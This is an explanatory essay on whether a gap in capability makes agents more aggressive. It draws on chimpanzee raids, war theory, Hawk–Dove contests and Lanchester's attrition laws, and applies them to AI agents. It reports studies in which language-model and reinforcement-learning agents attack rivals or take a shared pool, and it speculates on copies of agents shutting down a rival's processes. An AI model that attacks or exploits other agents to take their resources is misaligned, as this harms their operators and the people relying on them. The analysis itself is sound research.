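# Does capability asymmetry predict aggression among artificial agents?

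## The question and two opposite predictions

Capability asymmetry is a difference in what two agents or groups of agents can do overall, whether through numbers, skill, speed, information or resources. Researchers who study animals, small human societies and states have argued for decades over whether such a difference makes violence more likely. Some, in work that began with wild chimpanzees, expect killing where the attackers can do it safely. Others, drawing on political science and the theory of contests, expect the most conflict between sides of about equal strength, because a plainly weaker side has good reason to give way. The same question now arises for artificial agents: is an AI agent, or a group of them, more likely to attack another when it is much stronger?

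Such agents will meet more and more often. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives several reasons. Technical progress and publicity drive adoption, including in financial trading and military strategy. Agents that act and adapt on their own have an advantage over systems that wait for a human. The more agents people deploy, the more those agents interact. Two agents that each serve their owners faithfully can still clash if the owners want incompatible things.

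### Terms

An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, so a chimpanzee, a state and a computer program can all be agents. Hammond and colleagues reserve the term for the more autonomous and goal-directed AI systems, but acknowledge that the line between an "AI agent" and a mere "AI system" is not always clear. A coalition is two or more agents acting together.

In a hypothetical example, two companies run equally skilled software agents on a shared computer cluster. The first company has a hundred agents and the second has ten, so the capability asymmetry favours the first. But on one machine, six of the second company's agents work beside a single agent of the first. The local imbalance of power, meaning the difference in fighting strength between the agents present at an encounter, therefore favours the second company. If the six agents shut down the lone agent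 and take its computing time, they commit aggression, meaning an action that removes, disables or damages another agent, or takes its resources by force.

Now suppose that no agent shuts another down, but the machine's rules let one agent claim computing time last, after seeing the others' claims, and with no upper limit. This agent may be no cleverer than the others, but it has positional power, an advantage that comes from the rules rather than from ability. If it keeps taking all the remaining time while the others' jobs stall, it gains at their expense without attacking them, which is exploitation.

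*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) sets up almost exactly this situation. Four copies of the same language model draw on a shared pool that regrows each round. In one version, a "boss" moves last and sees what the other three took, but has the same limit on its share as they do. In another, a "king" moves last and may take everything left. Because all four agents are copies of one model, a difference in skill cannot explain what the king does.

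Writers on AI also use the term "conflict", often more broadly. Hammond and colleagues count as conflict any outcome in which agents with partly different goals miss a result that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Overfishing a shared fishery is a conflict in this sense, even if no one attacks anyone. Exploitation can fall outside even this definition. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that a bargain can be "peaceful, efficient, and acceptable to both parties" and still leave the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met, so a peaceful record is weak evidence that a strong agent treats a weak one well.

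### When an attack pays

An agent that weighs only its own gains and losses attacks when

*pV − c > s*

where *p* is its chance of winning, *V* the value of the prize, *c* the cost of attack (what the attacker expects to lose by attacking, later retaliation included) and *s* what it gets by staying at peace. The loser gets none of the prize, and the attacker pays *c* whether it wins or loses. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, applies the same test to two states that dispute territory. Powell sets the value of the whole territory at 1, so a state prefers war when *p − c* exceeds the value it places on its present share.

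Greater strength can change the other terms as well as *p* and *c*. When only *p* and *c* change, asymmetry can make attacking better than peace. Suppose two agents divide a resource worth 100 evenly, so that peace is worth 50 to each. If they are equally strong, each wins half the time, and if the attacker would lose 20 by fighting, attacking yields 30, which is less than 50. If one agent is much stronger, with a 90 percent chance of winning and a loss of only 5 from fighting, attacking yields 85. On these figures, asymmetry causes aggression.

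| Situation of the would-be attacker | *p* | *V* | *c* | *s* | *pV − c* | Does attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strength | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 30 | No |
| Much stronger, nothing else changes | 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 50 | 85 | Yes |
| Much stronger, but the victim's work produces part of the prize | 0.9 | 60 | 5 | 50 | 49 | No |
| Much stronger, but others retaliate | 0.9 | 100 | 45 | 50 | 45 | No |
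| Much stronger, and the weaker side gives way | 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 88 | 85 | No |

In the last row, the weaker agent gives up most of the resource and keeps only 12. Fighting would give it a one-in-ten chance of winning 100, or 10 on average, before subtracting its losses from the fighting. Both sides do better with the deal than with a fight. Agents may still fail to reach such deals, and strength has two opposing effects on whether they do. Powell explains that a weakening state becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival knows this and demands more.

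Strength can also raise *V*. Suppose an agent holds half of a resource and has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it in a fight, but would lose 20 by fighting whether or not it wins. If the whole resource is worth 100 to the agent, it stays at peace, because attacking yields 40 on average and peace yields 50. If greater skill lets it turn the same resource into something worth 1,000, attacking yields 580 and peace yields 500, so the same loss of 20 no longer deters it.

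Mohseni relies on a similar effect in a model of relations between humans and AI, where a given loss that humans can impose becomes a smaller fraction of what the AI can produce as the AI grows more capable. Capability also affects how much the AI depends on what humans supply, how much humans would lose from a breakdown, and bargaining power. Mohseni assumes that these shift in the AI's favour as capability grows but does not derive it, so "assumption" seems the right label. Between two AI agents, any of them could shift differently.

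How easy it is to attack also depends on things besides relative strength. Political scientists use the term "offense-defense balance" for how much easier it is to attack than to defend. Two equally strong agents may each be able to cripple the other easily by striking first, and a very strong agent may face a target that is hard to reach. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, disputes the usual view that an advantage for attackers is dangerous because even a state content with what it has may strike out of fear. Whichever view is right, finding that easy attacks are common would not show that unequal strength causes them.

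### Two predictions

The imbalance-of-power hypothesis comes from primatology. Joseph Manson and Richard Wrangham foreshadowed it in a 1991 article on chimpanzees and humans, and Wrangham's *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing* (1999) stated it in full. Wrangham proposed that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for groups to kill their neighbours: hostility between the groups, and an imbalance of power large enough that one party can attack the other with impunity. Where both hold, natural selection favours a tendency to hunt and kill rivals. The argument depends mainly on *c*. Killing a neighbour weakens a rival group in later contests, but an animal that risks crippling wounds for a share of that benefit will usually lose more than it gains. When several attackers catch one victim alone, the risk to each almost disappears, so even a modest benefit is enough to favour killing.

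The hypothesis predicts killing only where there is hostility, a condition readers often overlook. Critics asked Wrangham whether chimpanzees should then kill whenever they notice weakness. Wrangham (2010), in *Chimpanzee Violence is a Serious Topic*, answered that a lone male ordinarily meets larger parties of his own community, and that the hypothesis predicts no killing there because the hostility is missing. He also agreed that the hypothesis does not fully explain violence in general. Applied to software, it would predict attacks where the agents are already rivals and the stronger side runs almost no risk, not every time a strong agent meets a weak one.

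The imbalance that matters is between the parties that meet. Chimpanzee communities split into small parties that later rejoin, so a community with fewer males can still bring more of them to a particular meeting. The hypothesis also depends on how the attacker perceives the imbalance. *Born to Live*, a critique of the hypothesis, quotes a formulation in which Wrangham makes the *perception* that an opponent is vulnerable the necessary and sufficient condition. On this formulation, the *p* and *c* in the rule are the attacker's estimates, so an agent that overrates itself may attack where a better informed one would hold back.

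The parity prediction is that fights are most likely, or most damaging, between evenly matched sides, because each may expect to win. One argument for it, which Powell quotes from the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, is that a side with a large advantage "need not fight at all to get what it wants", and its weaker opponent would be foolish to start a battle. The last row of the table shows this case, in which inequality raises *s* for the strong side and leads to peace.

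The other argument is that agents may fight because they misjudge their chances of winning. If the two equal agents each believe they have a 75 percent chance, each expects 55 from attacking and 50 from peace, so both want to fight. Their estimates add up to 150 percent, so at least one must be wrong. If they agreed on the odds, they could not both want to fight. Their chances would add up to 100 percent, so together they could expect at most the prize minus their losses from fighting, while peace gives them the whole prize. Powell proves this for states that are risk-neutral or risk-averse. Mutual optimism comes easily when strengths are close but is hard to sustain when one side is ten times stronger. In models of contests, matched opponents also tend to fight longer and harder once they start.

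The names used in political science can be misleading. The "balance-of-power" school holds that *equal* power keeps the peace because it limits what each side dares to demand, which is closer to Wrangham's view. The "preponderance-of-power" school, to which Organski belonged, holds the parity prediction. Much of the disagreement depends on *s*. If a victim has nothing to offer, or no way to offer it, strength acts through *p* and *c* and makes attack more likely. If the weak can offer enough to avoid an attack, the strong may have no reason to use violence.

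### What "predicts" can mean

The claim that asymmetry predicts aggression may mean that attacks are more frequent *per encounter* when strengths are unequal. Testing this requires counting the encounters without attacks too. Suppose matched groups meet 1,000 times and fight ten times, while unequal groups meet 20 times and fight twice. The matched groups have five times as many fights, but an encounter between unequal groups is ten times as likely to lead to one.

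A correlation across pairs is the different claim that pairs with a large gap in overall strength fight more, or less, than pairs with a small one. Most statistical studies of war look for this kind of correlation, and their results conflict. Powell lists studies that found equality safer, studies that found inequality safer, one that found that the relation changed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and others that found no significant relation. Almost thirty years later, *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) still reports no consensus. Part of the difficulty is that pairs differ in much besides relative strength. Hegre, in *Gravitating toward War*, argues that large and powerful countries have more ability and more incentive to fight, and that most studies don't account for size properly. Two great powers may be as evenly matched as two microstates, but we shouldn't expect both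 pairs to fight equally often.

The strongest claim is causal, that changing one side's strength while holding everything else fixed changes the rate of attack. Field researchers can partly test this. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* describes experiments in which researchers played the recorded call of a strange male, and only parties with at least three adult males approached. The intruder stayed the same while the number of listeners varied, although the researchers did not choose which chimpanzees travelled together. With software, an experimenter can replay the same encounter many times and change only one number. But replacing a small model with a larger one changes more than strength, because the two may also differ in training and habits.

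### Two kinds of artificial agent

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It learns a policy, which is a rule that turns observations into actions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such agents learn at once in a shared environment, each for its own reward. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built a game called Gathering, in which two agents pick up apples worth one point each. Either can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a set time. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The agents act at random at first and come to rely on learned estimates of the reward each action will bring. Each treats its opponent as part of the environment and does not reason about what the opponent is learning.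 Leibo and colleagues measure aggressiveness by how often an agent fires while both are in play. They label the length of the removal "conflict-cost", which is easy to misread because the victim bears that cost. For the attacker, a longer removal means more apples, so in the rule above it raises *V* and does not change the direct cost of firing.

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that repeatedly receives a description of its surroundings and replies with an action. Usually it gets no further training in that environment. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed such agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where every move uses energy and an agent with none left dies. At each step the agent sees the squares around it, writes out its reasoning and leaves itself a note. It remembers the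 last three steps. It can move, stay put, reproduce, share energy or attack, and an attack eliminates another agent and takes its energy. The instructions describe the world and the available actions but do not include a goal of surviving or winning. Because the researchers do not give the agent a *V* or an *s*, they have to infer what it treats as worth having from when it attacks and when it does not.

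## How unequal strength changes the cost of a fight

Wrangham's argument depends on the risk to each attacker falling steeply as attackers come to outnumber their victim. This can be checked using two sets of equations for losses in battle that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. In one set, extra attackers make the risk to each of them very small, while in the other they help much less. Both sets assume that everyone fights to the end, but biologists who study contests between animals usually assume that a weaker animal can leave, in which case unequal strength may prevent a fight altogether.

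### Lanchester's two laws

One side starts with *m*₀ fighters and the other with *n*₀, and *m* and *n* are the numbers still fighting at a later moment. Each fighter on the first side disables opponents at a rate *a*, and each on the second side at a rate *b*, so *a* and *b* measure individual skill, including the effect of weapons.

Suppose first that the fighters pair off in duels. If *l* duels are under way at a given moment, then

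d*m*/d*t* = −*bl* and d*n*/d*t* = −*al*.

Dividing one equation by the other removes *l*. The first side loses *b*/*a* fighters for each one the second side loses, however many comrades are waiting behind. Adding up the losses from the start gives

*a*(*m*₀ − *m*) = *b*(*n*₀ − *n*),

and the first side wins if *am*₀ > *bn*₀. This is the linear law, in which a group's strength is its skill multiplied by its numbers. Lanchester reached the same result for armies that fire blindly into an area. A larger army then inflicts more hits but also offers more targets, and the two effects cancel.

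Now suppose that every fighter can reach every opponent, so that several can gang up on one. Each side loses fighters at a rate that depends on how many opponents it faces:

d*m*/d*t* = −*bn* and d*n*/d*t* = −*am*.

Dividing again gives d*m*/d*n* = *bn*/*am*, so the exchange of losses shifts in favour of whichever side has more fighters left. Rearranging this to *am* d*m* = *bn* d*n* and adding up from the start gives

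*a*(*m*₀² − *m*²) = *b*(*n*₀² − *n*²),

and the first side wins if *am*₀² > *bn*₀². This is the square law. Numbers count twice in it, because a larger group lands more blows and also spreads the blows it receives over more members.

If a side is outnumbered three to one, then *n*₀ = 3*m*₀ and the condition for winning becomes *am*₀² > 9*bm*₀². Its fighters must therefore be more than nine times as effective as their opponents. Under the linear law, they would need to be more than three times as effective.

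If the two sides are equally skilled and the smaller one fights until it has no fighters left, the larger side has *m*₀ − *n*₀ fighters left under the linear law and √(*m*₀² − *n*₀²) under the square law, where *m*₀ and *n*₀ are the starting sizes of the larger and smaller sides.

| Starting numbers | Larger side's survivors, linear law | Risk to each of its members | Larger side's survivors, square law | Risk to each of its members |
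|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 9 | 1 | 90% | 4.36 | 56% |
| 3 against 1 | 2 | 33% | 2.83 | 6% |
| 8 against 1 | 7 | 12.5% | 7.94 | 0.8% |

Johnson and MacKay (2015) calculate in *Fight the power* that a fighter whose side has a *k*-to-one advantage dies with probability 1/*k* under the linear law, which describes a series of duels, and about 1/(2*k*²) under the square law. When eight attackers catch one victim, each attacker's risk under the square law is therefore about a sixteenth of the risk under the linear law. Johnson and MacKay take this result as strong support for Wrangham. The lower risk may also help explain why individuals join a raid when each could stay at home and let the others take the risk.

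The loss of 0.06 of a fighter assumes that fighters wear each other down with many blows. If a single lucky blow can kill, the lone victim lands the first killing blow one time in nine, and the attackers lose about 0.13 of a fighter on average. Space also limits how many can attack at once. Johnson and MacKay suggest that perhaps three or four unarmed attackers can reach one victim at the same time. If only four of the eight can reach it, the attackers lose about 0.125 of a fighter instead of 0.06, which is still an eighth of what they would lose in duels.

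Which law applies depends a good deal on terrain. In 1867 about a thousand Sioux warriors under Crazy Horse attacked 26 US soldiers and a few armed civilians behind a ring of wagons. According to Johnson and MacKay, the warriors charged on foot up a narrow ravine, where the men in front blocked the aim of those behind, while several soldiers could fire at each man who reached the front. The soldiers therefore had the advantage at the head of the ravine, even though the Sioux had an enormous advantage overall. The Sioux withdrew after several hours.

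Two sides with equal total strength can also be unequal in a particular battle. If 100 fighters meet 100 equally skilled opponents in one battle, neither law favours either side. But if the opponents arrive as two separate groups of 50, under the square law the undivided force has 87 fighters left after the first battle and 71 after the second. If the opponents arrive one at a time, the undivided force loses about half a fighter in all. Under the linear law, splitting up makes no difference and both sides destroy each other. So under the square law, an attacker has a reason to look for stragglers even when the two groups have the same overall capability.

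### When the weaker side can leave

Geoffrey Parker argued in 1974 that animals should assess an opponent's ability to win a fight before committing to one, and that the weaker should often give way. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, which no rare alternative can beat once the whole population has adopted them. They concluded that a difference between the contestants usually settles a contest without escalation. Fights can still escalate when the contestants have imperfect information about that difference.

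The Hawk–Dove game shows why. Two animals want a resource worth *R*. A Hawk escalates, and a Dove retreats from an opponent that escalates. Two Doves share the resource. In a version that Geritz (2016) set as a student exercise, the stronger animal wins a fight between two Hawks with probability θ, and the loser pays a cost *C*. A fight is then worth

θ*R* − (1 − θ)*C* to the stronger animal and (1 − θ)*R* − θ*C* to the weaker one.

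A retreating animal gains and loses nothing, so the weaker animal does better by retreating from a Hawk when θ, the stronger animal's chance of winning, exceeds *R*/(*R* + *C*). This is the retreat condition. If the resource is worth *R* = 100 and the loser of a fight loses *C* = 50, the condition holds when θ exceeds two-thirds.

| Stronger animal's chance of winning | Value of a fight to the stronger | Value of a fight to the weaker | What happens |
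|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (equal) | 25 | 25 | Both fight |
| 0.6 | 40 | 10 | Both fight |
| 0.7 | 55 | −5 | The weaker retreats |
| 0.9 | 85 | −35 | The weaker retreats |

At 0.9 the stronger animal is willing to fight but doesn't have to, because its opponent leaves and it gets the whole 100. At 0.5 each animal gets 25 on average, although sharing would have given each of them 50. Neither can safely back down, and the game doesn't include negotiation, which might have let them agree to share.

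In teaching notes from the University of Helsinki, Geritz calls playing Hawk when stronger and Dove when weaker the "Assessor" strategy, and asks whether assessment is still worthwhile given that it may take time or energy. With the figures above and θ at 0.9, an Assessor in a population of Assessors averages 50 before subtracting the effort of assessment, if it is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker animal. In the same population, an animal that always plays Hawk gains 100 when stronger and loses 35 when weaker, for an average of 32.5, and one that always plays Dove averages 25. Assessment is therefore worthwhile as long as it lowers the average payoff by less than 17.5.

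The parity prediction is fragile when losing a fight costs more than the resource is worth. *R*/(*R* + *C*) is then below one-half, and an animal that knows it is even slightly weaker should retreat from a Hawk, so fights happen only if the animals are unsure which of them is weaker. High costs can also sustain a convention in which the *stronger* animal always retreats. If the resource is worth 100, losing costs 200, and the stronger animal wins 60 percent of fights, a fight is worth −20 on average even to the stronger animal. Parker and Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, found that if animals sometimes fight by mistake when they should retreat, selection can eliminate such conventions and leave only the commonsense one, in which the weaker animal retreats.

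A weaker animal can have more reason to persist in a fight than a stronger one. Parker and Rubenstein also considered animals that differ both in how fast a fight wears them down and in how much they value the resource. In that case, the animal with the lower ratio of value to rate of loss should leave first. Suppose a strong animal loses 1 unit a minute fighting over food worth 10 units to it, while a starving rival loses 2 units a minute but values the food at 30. The ratios are 10 and 15, so the stronger animal should leave.

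In Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar's sequential assessment model, each exchange of displays or blows gives both animals another noisy sample of their relative fighting ability. The weaker animal soon detects a large gap and leaves, but when the gap is small, both need many samples before either can be confident that it is losing. According to the University of Maryland's *Sequential assessment*, the model predicts that fights last longer and cost more as the difference in fighting ability shrinks. Animals that meet repeatedly may not need to assess each other from scratch each time, since a regular loser can learn to defer.

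Male dung flies, which struggle over females, behave roughly as these models suggest. *Dung fly struggles* found that an attacker gives up sooner the larger the current owner is relative to the attacker. Struggles between two small males lasted about as long as those between two large males, and both differed from struggles between males of unequal size. Relative size, rather than absolute size, therefore seems to matter. Attackers also persisted longer over larger females, as expected if the value of the prize matters too.

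### Why the two approaches disagree

Lanchester's equations give the cost of a fight that happens, and the contest models predict whether it will happen, so the two do not contradict each other mathematically. Which approach is the better guide depends largely on two facts about the situation.

The weaker side can avoid a fight only if it can detect the gap and get away. A sleeping or cornered victim can't retreat, however clearly the retreat condition holds. Hiding can also change the fight itself. In 1962 S. J. Deitchman modelled an ambush by letting the hidden side aim at visible targets, as in the square law, while its victims fire blindly, as in the linear law. The hidden side wins if *a*/*b* > *n*₀²/(2*m*₀), where *m*₀ is the number of ambushers and *n*₀ the number of victims. Ten ambushers against 100 victims need a ratio above 500. If concealment makes each ambusher a thousand times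 as effective as a victim firing blindly, the ambushers win and half of them survive. Johnson and MacKay apply this to insurgencies, where a powerful army's extra troops may mainly give hidden fighters more to shoot at. They also cite research finding that over the last half-century stronger states have tended to lose the wars they started. An overall advantage in numbers can therefore be a poor guide to an attacker's *c*.

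The attacker's motive also differs between the Hawk–Dove game and Wrangham's account. In the Hawk–Dove game, the winner gains only the present resource, so it has no reason to keep fighting once the loser leaves. Wrangham's attackers also benefit from the rival's absence in later contests. Wrangham estimated that killing one member of a group of ten cuts its fighting power by 10 percent. If later fights follow the square law, the loss is 19 percent, because the group's strength falls from 100 (10²) to 81 (9²). An attacker with this motive has a reason to chase a fleeing victim, and to approach quietly so that the victim doesn't flee too soon.

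Assuming the square law, each attacker in a party of eight that catches one victim should join if its benefit from the killing exceeds 0.8 percent of the loss it would suffer by dying. If the attackers had to fight the victim one at a time, the benefit would have to exceed 12.5 percent of that loss. Low risk to the attackers therefore matters most where removing the rival brings a small but lasting gain.

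### What animals do

Evidence from primates supports both sides, depending on the species. *Close encounters of the friendly kind* (Grueter and Pozzi, 2025) reviews peaceful meetings between primate groups and the conditions that favour them. Some of the studies it cites, including one on mountain gorillas, fit the parity prediction because the most intense contests were between groups of similar size. In other species, contests are more likely to escalate when one group has the advantage and uses it to intimidate the other.

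Researchers may disagree about this partly because they measure different things. A long, noisy standoff between matched groups counts as an intense contest, though it may injure nobody, while a brief attack by many on one can kill. Johnson and MacKay suggest that equal numbers may deter both sides from a serious fight. If so, the same population could have frequent contests between equal groups and frequent killings when the imbalance is large.

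Strength is only one of many influences on whether groups fight. Grueter and Pozzi list 68 primate species in which observers have recorded tolerant or friendly encounters between groups, and in 22 of them encounters are usually peaceful. Abundant or evenly spread food reduces the value of driving neighbours away. The risk of falling makes fighting more dangerous in trees, so they expect fewer physical conflicts there than on the ground. They also warn that observers miss peaceful meetings more easily than fights. This would inflate estimates of how often encounters turn violent. It would also distort comparisons between matched and unequal groups if observers miss more peaceful meetings between matched groups than between unequal ones, or the reverse.

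Larger groups usually win. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* (Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of conflicts between animal groups, and in 25 of them the larger group won more often than chance would predict. Seven found no effect of size, and one, on vervet monkeys, found that smaller groups won more often. The paper also examined vervets in South Africa, where larger groups were more spread out, and groups that were less spread out than their opponents were more likely to win. A large group can't use its full strength if its members are too far apart to join the fight. These results concern *p*, the chance of winning, but they don't show what the winners lost by fighting or whether their advantage made them start the conflict.

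Direct tests of Lanchester's laws on animal casualties are rare. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, knew of no study that had checked whether the models predict how many animals die. Data on human battles did not generally support the square law, even where armies could concentrate their attacks. Johnson and MacKay also found that battle outcomes more often resemble the linear law, partly because a side with fewer fighters can usually act to reduce its disadvantage. They think raids on one or two victims are different, since a lone victim has nobody to stand back to back with. This argument is plausible but doesn't rest on measured casualties from raids.

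Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons also doubted that equations written for guns suit animals that bite and grapple. A strong animal can use its strength both to injure and to protect itself, whereas a gun doesn't stop incoming bullets. In one version of their revised model, a group's strength is proportional to its numbers and to the square of its members' skill. A side facing three times its own number then needs fighters only about 1.7 times as good, instead of nine times as good. Extra attackers may also bring diminishing returns, with the tenth adding much less than the second.

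In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) counted deaths when a fixed number of strong Australian meat ants fought increasing numbers of weaker Argentine ants in simple and complex arenas. Fewer meat ants died in the complex arenas, where numbers should matter less. Simulated battles showed the same pattern. These results support Lanchester's central idea that the advantage of numbers depends on the surroundings, but they do not establish that a group's strength in the open rises with exactly the square of its size.

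Lanchester's laws did less well in a test on fish. In *Applying Lanchester's laws to the interspecific competition of coral reef fish*, Černý, Lee and colleagues (2018) recorded which fish displaced which on a reef in French Polynesia. They found some support for the linear law, but a simpler model using only body size did better than either law. However, at least 389 of the 485 encounters they analysed were between single fish, which left at most 96 for studying the effect of numbers. Černý and colleagues pointed out that one-on-one contests can't distinguish the laws, because one squared is still one. Earlier researchers had tried to distinguish them that way, and some had also ignored differences in skill between species.

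### What the laws would mean for software agents

Lanchester's equations have had practical use in video games, where software has fought many battles. Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015), in *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, simulated fights between armies in StarCraft, a strategy game, with each unit following a simple script. Raising army size to the power of about 1.56 predicted the results best. This exponent is roughly midway between the linear law's 1 and the square law's 2. With it, eight units would lose about 0.2 of a unit in destroying one equally skilled unit, compared with 1 under the linear law and 0.06 under the square law.

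The team then built the formula into a game-playing program, which used it to decide when to attack and when to retreat. The program won more often than a version that relied on simulated battles, so estimating the imbalance can be useful to an attacker. But the program attacks when it has the local advantage because its designers wrote that rule for a game in which the goal is to destroy the enemy. Its behavior provides little evidence about whether an agent without such a rule would attack.

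The assumptions behind Lanchester's laws often fail even in games. Uriarte and Ontañón (2016), in *Combat Models for RTS Games*, point out that the laws require identical units, each able to attack any opponent. In StarCraft, some ground units can't hit flying ones, however many ground units there are. *A Metamodel for Describing the Outcomes of the Mana Cellular Automaton Combat* reports that in several cases, battles between simple simulated agents caused about equal losses on both sides despite unequal numbers. Lanchester's equation tended to work best when the agents stayed in a single clump.

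Applying these laws to attacks between AI agents outside games is inference. The nearest equivalent of the square law would be an attack that many copies of an agent can run in parallel against a target that can deal with only a few of them at a time. If eight copies each tried a different way to shut down a rival's process, the rival would have to divide its response among them. But if every attempt had to pass through one login service that accepts a single request at a time, seven copies would wait while one tried. That looks more like the ravine, so the linear law would be the better guess.

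Copies could also fail together. In Lanchester's model, fighters fall one by one, but a flaw in one copy of a program is normally present in all the others, so a single countermeasure might stop the whole group. Numbers cannot always replace skill either, since a thousand copies of a weak agent may repeat the same failed attempt while one stronger agent finds a way in. For software, a large advantage in numbers could therefore mean anything from an attack with almost no losses to no useful advantage.

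The retreat condition may not hold for software agents. An animal can walk away from a fruit tree, but a software agent can release a disputed file or stop asking for computing time only if its instructions allow it to give up the task. An agent that must finish a job on a particular machine may be unable to retreat, even when it can tell that its opponent is stronger.

It is also unclear what counts as a "loss" for an agent with backups. Ant colonies offer a partial comparison. Scientific American's *Battles among Ants Resemble Human Warfare* describes a species in which small workers take most of the casualties at the front, while larger fighters, some of them 500 times as heavy, stay relatively safe. The colony risks the workers it can replace easily. If an operator can restart a disabled agent from a saved copy in seconds, losing the running copy may matter even less, and an attack could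 do the attacker little harm under either law. The remaining harm would be what a backup does not undo, such as lost access rights, wasted computing time, or the reaction of people who notice the attack.

Copies of one agent might have less reason to fight each other. *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives* models two equally strong rival ant queens, one of which can decline to fight. Declining is better when the chance that a fight would kill both exceeds (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* is their relatedness. For full sisters, with *r* at 0.75, the threshold is one in seven. If we treat two programs with identical goals as having an *r* of 1, the threshold falls to zero, and any risk of losing both is reason enough not to fight. The analogy fails once the copies work for different owners, because identical code does not give them a shared interest.

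Backups protect victims as well. A chimpanzee community that loses a male may need many years to replace him, which makes the killing valuable to its neighbours. An AI agent that disables a rival may face the same rival a minute later. If eight attackers each disable one copy an hour and the defender's operator restores ten an hour, the attackers make no lasting progress. They would also have to destroy the backups, or take away the computing power and access that the restored copies need.

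## What chimpanzee killings show about numbers and opportunity

Wrangham's hypothesis requires hostile groups to meet often when one is much stronger than the other. Chimpanzee groups do so because their communities, which may have fewer than 30 members or nearly 200, split into the shifting parties described earlier. Primatologists call this fission-fusion grouping. A male whose community has 20 other males may therefore be feeding alone near the border, too far from the others to get help, when ten neighbours arrive.

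Neighbours sometimes go looking for such a victim. Watts and Mitani (2001), in *Boundary patrols and intergroup encounters in wild chimpanzees*, describe 52 patrols by the largest known chimpanzee community, at Ngogo in Uganda's Kibale National Park. The chimpanzees patrolled about once every ten days, in parties averaging 13 members, almost all male. They walked in single file, were unusually quiet, seldom ate, and stopped to listen, sniff the ground and inspect nests. When chimpanzees catch a neighbour, at least one usually tries to hold it down while the others attack. The victim can then hardly strike back, so the attackers may be even safer than Lanchester's square law implies.

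Patrolling is still risky because a patrol may run into a stronger party. In Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire, one community patrolled much less often when it was down to four males.

### The record of killings

In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) pooled five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four communities of bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest living relative. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, in 15 of the 18 communities. Observers saw 58 and inferred 41 from strong evidence, such as a body covered in bite wounds. The other 53 were suspected, for example because a healthy animal had vanished, and most of the analysis leaves them out.

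In 62 of the 99 observed or inferred cases, the victim came from another community, even though chimpanzees could attack members of their own community every day and seldom meet anyone else. At Kanyawara, another site in Kibale, they encountered neighbours on about 2 percent of the days when researchers followed them. Hostility between communities therefore seems to matter a great deal, as Wrangham proposed. But the other 37 killings took place within communities, so his hypothesis can't explain all lethal violence among chimpanzees.

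Wilson and colleagues knew how many adults and adolescents were on each side in 30 killings between communities. The median ratio of attackers to defenders was eight to one, with a range from one to one up to 32 to one. Attacking parties had a median of nine males, while the victims' parties had a median of no males and one female. Mothers with infants were more common targets than isolated males.

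Wilson and colleagues also asked why some communities kill more than others. They compared 16 statistical models of the number of killings by each community, adjusted for years of observation. Three variables represented the idea that killing is an evolved strategy: the number of males aged 12 or over, population density, and whether the chimpanzees were eastern or western. The other three represented human impact: whether researchers had fed the chimpanzees, the size of the protected area, and a rating of human disturbance.

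The best model used only the number of males and population density, and had 6.8 times as much support as the model with all three human-impact variables. Averaged across the models, each additional male is associated with about 8 percent more killings, so a community with ten more males would have roughly twice as many. However, the result depends on which data are included.

| Data used | More males, more killings? | Higher density, more killings? |
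|---|---|---|
| Observed and inferred killings, 18 communities | Yes | Yes |
| The same, without Ngogo | Unclear | Yes |
| Suspected killings added | Yes | Unclear |
| Bonobos added | Yes | Unclear |

"Unclear" means the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero. Ngogo had an unusually high rate of killing and unusually many males, so it strongly influences the estimate for males.

Even the full result does not directly test the imbalance-of-power hypothesis. The models include the number of males in a community but not in its neighbours, so they measure capability rather than capability asymmetry. They also combine killings of neighbours with killings inside the community. A community with more males might kill more just because it contains more potential killers. Watts and Mitani found some sign of this in patrols. Ngogo's chimpanzees patrolled more than twice as often as those at Gombe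 in Tanzania, but the average male at each site went on about 14 patrols a year.

### Killings without a count of meetings

The ratio of eight to one describes encounters that ended in a killing. It gives the chance that numbers were unequal when a killing took place, whereas the hypothesis concerns the chance of a killing when numbers are unequal. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

*P*(killing | imbalance) = *P*(imbalance | killing) × *P*(killing) / *P*(imbalance).

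The last term, the share of all meetings that are unequal, cannot be calculated from a list of killings. The table below uses invented figures to show how much this share matters. Each of three imaginary forests has 1,000 meetings between neighbouring parties and 30 killings, 27 of them in meetings where one side outnumbered the other by at least three to one.

| Invented forest | Unequal meetings | Killings in them | Killings per 100 unequal meetings | More equal meetings | Killings in them | Killings per 100 more equal meetings |
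|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 27 | 13.5 | 800 | 3 | 0.4 |
| B | 900 | 27 | 3 | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 970 | 27 | 2.8 | 30 | 3 | 10 |

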